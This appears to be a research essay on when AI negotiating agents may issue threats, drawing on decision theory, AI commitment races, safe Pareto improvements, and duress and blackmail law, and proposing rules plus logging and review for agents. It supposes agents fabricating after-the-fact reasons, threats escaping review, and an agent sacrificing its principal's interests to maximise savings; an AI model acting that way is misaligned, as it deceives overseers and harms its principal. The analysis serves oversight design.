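A responder who announces that he will sometimes reject an offer of 4 is trying to deter the proposer from making one. The announcement can also be contrived, for the same reason as a policy of refusing every greedy split. The same is true of a policy of ignoring all threats. Ignoring a threat can leave the agent worse off, and the policy is useful mainly because it discourages threats, so an agent that refuses to yield is itself relying on deterrence.

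In the passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky says the rule is meant to ensure that neither side gains by distorting its view of what is fair, not to retaliate harder against worse offers. The rule does destroy less value than revenge would, because it takes from the proposer only slightly more than he tried to gain. But any deterrent works by making an act unprofitable, so this shows only that the threat is proportionate, not that there is no threat.

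The rule works just as well for unfair demands, because it protects whatever division the agent starts with and doesn't determine which division is fair. Suppose a responder decides that the proposer deserves only 2 out of 10. He accepts every offer of 8 or more, and otherwise accepts with a probability just under 2 divided by whatever the proposer keeps. He would then reject an even split more than 60% of the time, and a proposer who knew this would do best to offer him 8.

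Deals can also fail when neither side is trying to exploit the other but they disagree about what is fair. If each side thinks it deserves 6 out of 10 and the proposer asks for 6, the responder will think the proposer's fair share is only 4. It therefore accepts with a probability just under 4/6, and slightly more than a third of these deals fail.

A more defensible way to distinguish the policy from extortion is to ask how much it would take from a party who responded to it optimally. Such a proposer keeps 5 under the fair version and 2 under the greedy one. Deciding which version is extortion requires a view about what each party should get, so logical decision theory can't replace the rule's question about entitlement.

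### Both sides can refuse to listen

The most serious objection is that a threatener can copy the target's strategy. The target commits to ignoring threats so that nobody will make them, but the threatener can commit to carrying them out so that targets will give in. Each wants to influence the other's choice without being influenced in return.

DiGiovanni (2023) develops this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, arguing that a policy of demanding a fair share and punishing unfair demands solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. You have no guarantee that the other side will do this, since you yourself refuse to choose your policy in response to its demands.

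His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will always demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may build their successors before they discover that the demands add up to 120%.

Both AIs can end up with nothing even if neither is foolish. Suppose they could split a resource evenly, but get nothing if bargaining fails. An AI expects to gain by demanding 60% if it thinks the chance of the other giving way is above 5/6. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept that demand slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so that whoever makes it does worse on average than with an even split. But the rule can discourage the demand only if the other AI knows about the rule before committing. An AI that puts the chance at 90% expects to get 54% of the resource by demanding 60%, so it commits to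 the demand. If both AIs do this, both get nothing.

Better reasoning would not necessarily make their estimates agree. DiGiovanni points out that two AIs could accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently or have learned from different opponents. An AI that has mostly met opponents who gave way will expect the next one to give way too. AIs may also face high-stakes bargains long before they become ideal reasoners.

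Some defenders of logical decision theory reply that moving first gains the other side nothing, because an agent can act on the policy it would have chosen before it learned of the other side's commitment. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some hasty commitments. But if both agents ignore what they have learned about each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously, and each will go straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

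There are still reasons to expect fair demands to be more common than greedy ones. Two agents that each demand half can always make a deal, whereas an agent that demands 60% fails against anyone who insists on half and against anyone like itself. DiGiovanni makes a similar point and expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this don't justify the confidence placed in them. Targets can also cooperate. If every company hit by ransomware refused to pay, the attacks would stop being profitable, even though each company might save money by paying once. But threateners could cooperate too, and nobody has shown that targets would always do it better.

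Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers outcomes that are worse for both sides but reduce its own payoff more. For example, an agent might go from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. If the other agent does the same from its own starting point, they should meet at a deal that wastes some value but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand.

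DiGiovanni describes how a procedure for ruling out the worst outcome could fail with an AI called Clippy, whose goals are hostile to ours, and one called Friendly. Clippy thinks Friendly will back down without the procedure and worries that Friendly will demand more with it, so Clippy declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if there had been no procedure.

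A different approach is to make failed bargains less destructive. DiGiovanni's agenda studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could agree to keep their demands the same but settle any deadlock by honouring the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. Surrogate goals, which Oesterheld and colleagues tried to implement in language models, are another example. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would choose an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded completely. If both AIs demanded 60%, each would then get at least 40% instead of nothing. The result depends on assumptions that the agenda still lists as open questions, including that agents can verify how the others would have behaved in other circumstances.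 It also does not stop agents from making excessive demands.

No agreed formal theory determines who would give way. One reader asked Samin for a version of logical decision theory from which his results could be derived mathematically, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying this was an open problem. Soares uses "logical decision theory" to mean whatever the correct, fully specified theory turns out to be. One missing piece is an account of what would have happened if an agent's reasoning had led to a different conclusion. A target needs this to know whether refusing would have prevented the threat. Functional decision theory is also controversial among academic philosophers. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, refereed a paper on it by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks their account is wrong.

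### Which deterrent messages survive

Under Samin's method, how often the supplier can heed the firm's threat to sue depends on who the supplier thinks has a right to the customer list. Without a threat, the firm would lose 20. If the firm commits itself to suing and the supplier copies the list anyway, the firm loses 25. A supplier that thinks it is entitled to copy the list must therefore heed the threat less than 20% of the time to make it unprofitable for the firm. But if the supplier thinks the firm has a right to the list, the fair outcome is that nobody copies it, so the supplier can heed the threat every time without giving the firm more than its due.

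The table applies this to several messages from the firm's agent, assuming the supplier can tell what the firm would do if pressure were useless.

| Message | Kind | Does a supplier that ignores contrived threats heed it? |
|---|---|---|
| "If you share our customers' data, we will close your access." (The firm would do so anyway.) | Deterrent | Yes |
| "Copy our list and we sue." (The firm would recover more than it spent.) | Deterrent | Yes |
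| "Copy our list and we sue." (The firm would lose money by suing.) | Deterrent | Yes if it accepts the firm's claim or expects a lawsuit anyway, otherwise rarely or never |
| "If you bid against us, we stop buying your parts." (The firm needs the parts.) | Deterrent | Rarely or never |
| "Cut your price by 10% or we buy elsewhere." (The firm has a cheaper seller.) | Compellent | Yes, if it would rather keep the business |
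| "Cut your price by 10% or we report you." (The firm would not otherwise report it.) | Compellent | Rarely or never |

So these agents respond to warnings, and perhaps to threats that protect a claim they accept, but not to deterrent threats in general. An agent allowed to deter but not compel could still send the useless message about the hospital bid, but not the useful one about a cheaper seller.

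The firm can make its threat to sue more effective by setting damages in the contract. If the damages for copying the list are 12 and a lawsuit costs the firm 8, suing earns it 4, so it would sue even a supplier that always ignores threats. The clause resembles a contrived threat in that it exists to influence the supplier, but unlike Alice's contract with a third party, it binds the supplier only if the supplier signs it. A supplier that gains from the contract as a whole has good reason to accept a clause that costs it nothing unless it copies the list.

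## Where the line falls in hard cases

A firm can write damages into its contract with a supplier, but its agent will also deal with attackers, debtors and competitors, who may have signed no contract or broken the one they signed. The table applies the report's tests to seven messages the agent might send. In these examples, suing over the files would cost the firm more than it recovered, and the victims of the fraud were other people.

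| Message | Deters or compels? | Would the act happen anyway? | Prior claim to what the agent demands? | Harm connected and proportionate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Return the files you copied or we sue." | Compels | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| "Stop the attack now under way or we cut your access." | Compels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| "Pay the overdue invoice or we end service." | Compels | Usually | Yes, unless the customer disputes the debt | Usually | Allowed |
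| "Improve your offer or we buy elsewhere." | Compels | Only if the firm has a better seller | No | Yes, since the firm only declines a deal | Allowed |
| "Pay us or we report your fraud." | Compels | Perhaps | No | No | Forbidden |
| "Do not enter our market or we undercut you at a loss." | Deters | No | No | No | Forbidden |
| "Harm our partner and we retaliate." | Deters | Usually not | The partner may have one | Unclear until the agent names the penalty | Allowed if the partner has asked and the agent names a fair penalty |

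A rule that permits deterrence but forbids compellence gets five of the seven cases wrong. It blocks the four acceptable compellent messages and allows an agent to threaten a new competitor with a price war. A rule based only on the prior claim gets one case wrong, "Improve your offer or we buy elsewhere".

### Attacks and unpaid bills

An agent that can cut an attacker's access has little reason to threaten to do so first, because that gives the attacker time to take more data. Such a message is useful mainly when the attack may be an accident. A supplier's faulty software might be flooding the firm's system with requests, and cutting its access would also stop the day's deliveries. A message demanding that the supplier stop the requests or lose access is still a warning, because the firm would cut access anyway to protect itself.

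Most sellers would end service over an unpaid bill without meaning to apply pressure. The hard cases are those where the two sides disagree about who owes what. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) summarises one that reached the UK Supreme Court. Times Travel, a travel agent, sold almost nothing but tickets for flights to and from Pakistan, and one airline operated all of those flights. Several travel agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. The airline then cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their contract, as it was entitled to do. To stay in business, Times Travel accepted a new contract in which it gave up its claim to the commission.

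The court let the new contract stand. Lord Hodge, for the majority, wrote that English courts had recognised duress by threat of a lawful act in two situations. In one, someone exploits his knowledge of a crime. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable and force him to drop it. Lord Hodge did not think the airline's conduct was reprehensible. 39 Essex Chambers' *Landmark Decision on the Scope of Economic Duress in English Contract Law* (2021) explains that Lord Burrows preferred a different test for the second situation. He would have asked whether the airline had deliberately made Times Travel more vulnerable and whether it genuinely believed it owed nothing. The trial judge had found that it did, so Lord Burrows reached the same result as the majority.

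A developer can set a stricter standard than the court did. Judges hesitate to undo commercial contracts because businesses need to rely on them, but telling an agent not to exploit a dispute makes no contract less reliable. If a customer is billed 100 and disputes 30 of it, the agent could threaten to end service over the other 70 and leave the 30 to a person or an arbitrator. The agent should also consider the effects of ending service. Shutting down a hospital's booking system over a small bill would be disproportionate even if the hospital plainly owed the money.

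### Hard bargaining and the law of duress

American courts can set aside a contract for duress if one party made a wrongful threat that left the other no reasonable alternative. Seidenfeld and Mungan's *Duress as Rent-Seeking* proposes that a threat to do something lawful is wrongful when its motive is rent-seeking, trying to take wealth from someone else rather than create it. Bayern's *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress* (2015) illustrates the test with a homeowner who tells his neighbour that he is going to plant trees. If the neighbour pays him not to, the deal is valid if he likes trees, but it is duress if he only wants the payment.

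By this test, "Improve your offer or we buy elsewhere" is rent-seeking when the firm has no better seller. Seidenfeld and Mungan therefore make an exception for refusing an offer during a negotiation, even one worth accepting. They argue that haggling is the most efficient way for two parties to learn whether a deal would create value. Suppose the firm would pay up to 100 for a part and the supplier would accept as little as 80. Neither knows the other's limit, and they can learn about it only by refusing offers.

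Elhauge also exempts ordinary haggling, but for a different reason. The supplier can get more than 80 only by refusing a price it would otherwise accept, and the firm can pay less than 100 only by doing the same. Both refusals are contrived threats, so under his test neither side has the better complaint.

The exception does not cover threats to break an existing contract. In *Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971), Austin was supplying gear parts that Loral needed for a Navy contract. Loral then won a second Navy contract and said it would buy from Austin only the parts for which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral ordered all the parts from Austin and paid more, even for parts already delivered. The court found duress. Austin could have rejected Loral's terms for the second order, but it had already promised to deliver the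 first set of parts.

Refusing a deal can also be abusive when the other side has nowhere else to go. In *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, Kiener and Patterson (2026) describe a manufacturer that needs a machine part to meet a deadline. Its regular supplier has the part in stock but demands five times the usual price. Kiener and Patterson call this coercive. Elhauge would probably agree, because he says much the same of a doctor who refuses to save Bill Gates's life for less than $1 billion when she would have treated him at her usual rate. But according to Bayern, Seidenfeld and Mungan's approach would enforce such contracts, because the seller threatens only not to sell. An agent that learns its customer can't buy elsewhere in time should ask its principal before charging more than usual.

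Bayern objects to the rent-seeking test mainly because a court can't check it. Almost anyone could claim to enjoy trees, and someone who truly enjoyed annoying his neighbour would pass the test. The operator of an AI agent can do somewhat better by rerunning the agent without the ability to threaten, but the rerun doesn't show how much the principal values the trees.

He also points out that the test would forbid people from threatening a valid lawsuit that would cost them more than they could recover. The firm's demand for its files is this kind of threat. Elhauge's test has the same problem when used alone. Bayern thinks enforcing clear property rights is generally cheaper than investigating what each owner wants.

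A right to do something does not always include a right to threaten it. Bayern imagines an environmentalist who wants to close a dry cleaner that uses a toxic solvent. She tells the owner to sell her the business for $50,000, less than it is worth, or she will open a cheaper shop across the street and run it without profit until his fails. She may be trying to get his property cheaply, or she may enjoy driving out a polluter, so the rent-seeking test gives no clear answer. Either way, she has no claim to his business at that price.

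The threat to undercut a new competitor also fails because the firm has no claim to a market without competitors. The chain store in Selten's paradox would make this threat. A truthful statement that the firm will match a competitor's price is different if matching it would be more profitable than losing customers. Selling below cost to drive out a competitor may also break competition law, so an agent shouldn't discuss prices with competitors unless its principal has taken legal advice.

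### Retaliating for a partner

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential victims of extortion can protect themselves by promising to help one another. It also warns that preparing to retaliate may look just like preparing to attack, and that counterthreats can make a conflict worse. A firm that says "Harm our partner and we retaliate" increases both risks because it doesn't specify what counts as harm or how it would respond. The threat could even cover a supplier that wins over the partner's customers with lower prices, which harms the partner but doesn't wrong it.

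Penalties can also add up. If copying the partner's files would gain the supplier 5 and the partner already threatens a penalty of 9, a second penalty of 9 from the firm may be excessive, although each would be reasonable alone. If the supplier has partners who make the same promise, one mistaken accusation could bring four companies into the dispute.

A narrower message avoids most of this: "If you copy our partner's files, we will close your access to ours." The firm would probably close that access anyway, since a supplier that steals from one customer may steal from another.

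### Restitution and the advantage of acting first

Once the supplier has copied the customer list, the firm's agent, if limited to deterrence, can no longer threaten a lawsuit to make the supplier return it. The supplier's agent could still threaten to retaliate if the firm tried to get the list back, so the restriction would favour whoever acted first.

It can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose, as before, that the list is worth 5 to the supplier and losing it costs the firm 20, while a lawsuit would cost the supplier 9 and the firm another 5. Suppose also that 15 of the firm's loss comes from the supplier's later use of the list, which a lawsuit would be too slow to prevent.

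| What happens after the copying | Supplier | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does nothing | +5 | −20 |
| The firm sues without making a demand | −4 | −25 |
| The supplier returns the list at once to avoid a lawsuit | 0 | −5 |
| The supplier returns the list and pays 3 in compensation | −3 | −2 |

If the firm is going to sue no matter what the supplier does, the supplier has no reason to return the list. A demand gives the supplier a reason to return it, and if it does, both sides avoid the cost of the lawsuit.

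Asking only for the list back would be too lenient, because the supplier would have nothing to lose by copying it. If the agent also demands 3 in compensation, copying is worth 5(1 − d) − 3d to the supplier on average, where d is the chance that the firm finds out. Copying is then profitable only if d is below 62.5%. A supplier that gets caught would still rather pay 3 than lose 4 by going to court.

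American extortion laws often make a similar exception. A commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature says it would hardly be fair to punish people for trying to recover their own goods. It mentions insurers, who often offer not to press charges if a thief returns valuable merchandise. According to the New York State Senate's *Larceny; defenses*, a person who threatens someone with a criminal charge has a defence if he reasonably believed the charge was true and only wanted the other person to make good the wrong it concerned. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's version also covers threats to sue, if the person making the threat honestly claims the property as restitution for the harm the lawsuit concerns.

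In *United States v. Avenatti*, Judge Raggi (2023) set out the limits that federal courts have developed on such claims. The threat has to be connected to the claim. To collect dues, a club may threaten to publish the names of members who owe them, but not to reveal a member's affair. The demand also can't go far beyond what the claim supports. In an earlier case, a woman who said she was a celebrity's unacknowledged child demanded $40 million and threatened to sell her story to a tabloid. The court thought it utterly implausible that a judge would award anything close to that much in child support.

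An agent could still abuse the exception, because nearly everyone can name an earlier situation they preferred. The firm might demand last year's lower price, for example, and claim it was only restoring the previous position. The exception must therefore cover only the return of what someone had a right to, which rules out an expired price. Very old grievances are also a problem, because the evidence fades and both sides may have done wrong since. A developer might let the agent act alone only on wrongs that the firm discovered in the past month.

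Mistaken accusations are more dangerous because they can look like successes. If defending a lawsuit would cost an honest supplier 4, it would rather pay 3 in compensation for a theft it did not commit. The agent's results would then list the case as "settled". To reduce this risk, the agent should have to show the supplier its evidence before demanding anything.

A firm might leave its list poorly protected, hoping to collect compensation. *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress* (Seidenfeld and Mungan, 2015) argues that agreements should be voidable if one party obtained them through investments made solely to transfer wealth. Limiting compensation to the firm's actual loss would also help, because the firm could then gain nothing by leaving the list exposed. The agent also should not add unrelated demands, as in "Return the files and cut your price by 10%".

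### Why the agent may not sell its silence

The firm may report a supplier's fraud and may ask the supplier for money. But "Pay us or we report your fraud" is blackmail, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in England. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, someone who makes a demand with menaces is guilty unless he believes both that he has reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes the judge Lord Atkin, who wrote in 1937 that what a person has to justify "is not the threat, but the demand". That principle doesn't explain why asking for money becomes unjustifiable when the alternative is a lawful report.

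Elhauge's explanation depends on whether the blackmailer would have revealed the secret anyway. Suppose the supplier has overcharged 50 other customers by 2 each, and a report would force it to repay the full 100. Gathering convincing proof would cost the firm 5, and the supplier would pay 30 to keep the matter quiet.

If the firm would not otherwise report the fraud, the threat is contrived. The customers get nothing whether or not the supplier pays. The deal only moves 30 from the supplier to the firm and wastes the 5 the firm spent on proof. If the firm would have reported the fraud anyway, the threat is a warning, and the deal benefits both parties. The supplier pays 30 instead of 100, and the firm receives 30. But the customers lose the 100 they would have got back. Elhauge thinks the public's interest in discovering crimes outweighs the parties' interest in hiding them, so the law is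 right to forbid the deal in both cases.

He is less certain about secrets that are embarrassing but not criminal. If a journalist would have published such a secret, he leaves it to other areas of law to decide whether she may sell her silence. He argues that people can settle lawsuits in exchange for money and confidentiality because they have already gathered the information and usually dislike each other, so they would probably have disclosed it anyway. But this makes the threat a warning, and on his own account, suppressing the information in a genuine warning endangers third parties. A settlement that hides a fraud from other customers should therefore trouble him as much as blackmail does.

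Kiener and Patterson offer a rival explanation. Drawing on the early modern philosopher Samuel Pufendorf, they argue that someone who obtains consent by improper means loses the standing to hold the other person to it. This explanation does not depend on predicting what the blackmailer would have done. They borrow two examples in which a customer demands entry to a nightclub's VIP area. In one, he threatens to stop coming, and in the other, he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, so the pressure is the same, but only the threat to lie invalidates the owner's consent.

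Blackmail is harder to explain because the threatened act, such as reporting a crime, is permissible. Kiener and Patterson say the wrong lies in using the report as leverage. They cite a 1954 case, *Shasta Water v Croke*, in which a creditor threatened a debtor with prosecution over an unrelated matter. The court refused to enforce the resulting agreement and said it would be void even if the debtor owed the money.

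This account captures the supplier's own complaint, which Elhauge's concern for the customers leaves out when the firm would have reported the fraud anyway. But it requires a way to tell which kinds of leverage are improper, and Kiener and Patterson rely on norms that vary with the context. An agent in an unfamiliar situation could more easily apply Elhauge's test, which at least identifies the facts it needs. Since both accounts condemn the message about fraud, a developer can forbid it without choosing between them.

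The firm may also be one of the victims. If the supplier overcharged it by 40, the firm has a claim to that money, and New York's defence might protect it if it threatens prosecution to get the money back. But if the firm stays silent once it has its 40, the other customers still don't know about the fraud. The agent can avoid this by writing "Repay the 40 or we sue" and letting the principal decide whether to report the fraud, regardless of whether the supplier pays.

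### A wording that handles these cases

The original rule allows threats to retaliate for harm but forbids threats made to obtain concessions. A more precise version would be:

1. The agent may warn of a lawful act that its principal would carry out even if it could not announce it.
2. The agent may threaten a lawful act to protect or recover something to which its principal has a prior claim, if the act is connected to the claim and proportionate to the loss. It may do the same for a partner that has asked for its help.
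3. The agent may decline or leave a deal because of that deal's terms, if this breaks no contract.
4. The agent may not make any other threat, whether to start, stop or prevent something.
5. The agent may never offer silence about wrongdoing in exchange for a benefit.
6. The agent must be truthful about what its principal will do and how likely it is, and must drop the threat if the other party complies.

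The new version refers to a claim instead of harm because a competitor can harm the firm without wronging it. The new version also doesn't mention deterrence or compellence, though a developer could still have people review compellent threats more closely.

The exception for leaving a deal covers only that deal's terms. The agent may walk away over the price of parts, but it may not threaten to stop buying them in order to keep the supplier from bidding for a hospital contract. Elhauge describes a landlord who had said he would rent to whoever bought his tenant's business, then refused unless the tenant gave him 45% of the sale price. A court held the threat improper. This limit would also have stopped an agent for the airline from refusing to supply new tickets unless Times Travel gave up its old claim, even though the English courts allowed this.

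The ban on selling silence is necessary because the first clause alone would permit a threat to report fraud when that threat is a genuine warning. The ban still allows the agent to agree to ordinary confidentiality terms, such as keeping a supplier's prices secret.

### What to log and what to refer to the principal

A reviewer can't tell from the agent's messages alone whether it complied, since the same words may be a warning or a contrived threat. The agent should therefore record its reasons before it sends a threat, because it could easily invent them afterwards.

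| What the reviewer needs to know | What the agent should record |
|---|---|
| What the agent threatened and demanded | The full exchange, including hints about consequences |
| Whether the act would happen anyway | A competing offer, cost figures, or a policy that predates the dispute |
| Whether the principal has a prior claim | The relevant contract term or law, and evidence of the wrong |
| Whether the harm is proportionate | Estimates of the loss and of the threatened harm, including other parties' penalties |
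| Whether the agent kept its word | The other party's response and what the principal and agent did next |

The reviewer should also check whether the contract already covers the circumstance the agent gives as its reason. In one of Elhauge's examples, a contract sets a higher price if costs rise by more than 10%. If costs then rise by 17%, a supplier that threatens to break the contract for that reason is probably making a contrived threat, because the parties had already agreed how to handle the increase.

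An agent's threats could escape review if the agent doesn't recognise them, so the reviewer should also read a sample of its other messages. The operator should save enough of each negotiation to rerun it with the agent unable to make threats.

Some decisions should go back to the principal, as the lawyer Michael Avenatti's conduct shows. He represented a youth basketball coach who had complaints against Nike, and threatened to hold a damaging press conference unless the company paid the coach $1.5 million and hired Avenatti himself to run an internal investigation, for which he wanted $15 million to $25 million. As Raggi recounts, he never told the coach about the demand that Nike hire him. The coach most wanted to return to his team, and Avenatti gave this up without consulting him. The appeals court upheld his extortion convictions, finding that he had no claim of his own to any payment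 from Nike.

Unlike Avenatti, an AI agent has no debts to pay off, but its developer may have trained it to maximise savings, and it could sacrifice a relationship that its principal values more than a discount. The agent should therefore get the principal's approval before it threatens to sue, makes a threat on behalf of a partner, or threatens to end a contract on which the other side depends. The principal should also decide whether to report a crime and how to handle disputed claims. The agent can act alone when it collects undisputed debts on the contract's terms or turns down an offer within limits the principal has set.

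An attack may leave the agent no time to ask for approval, so the principal can authorise it in advance to suspend access. The principal can still reserve the decision to end the contract.
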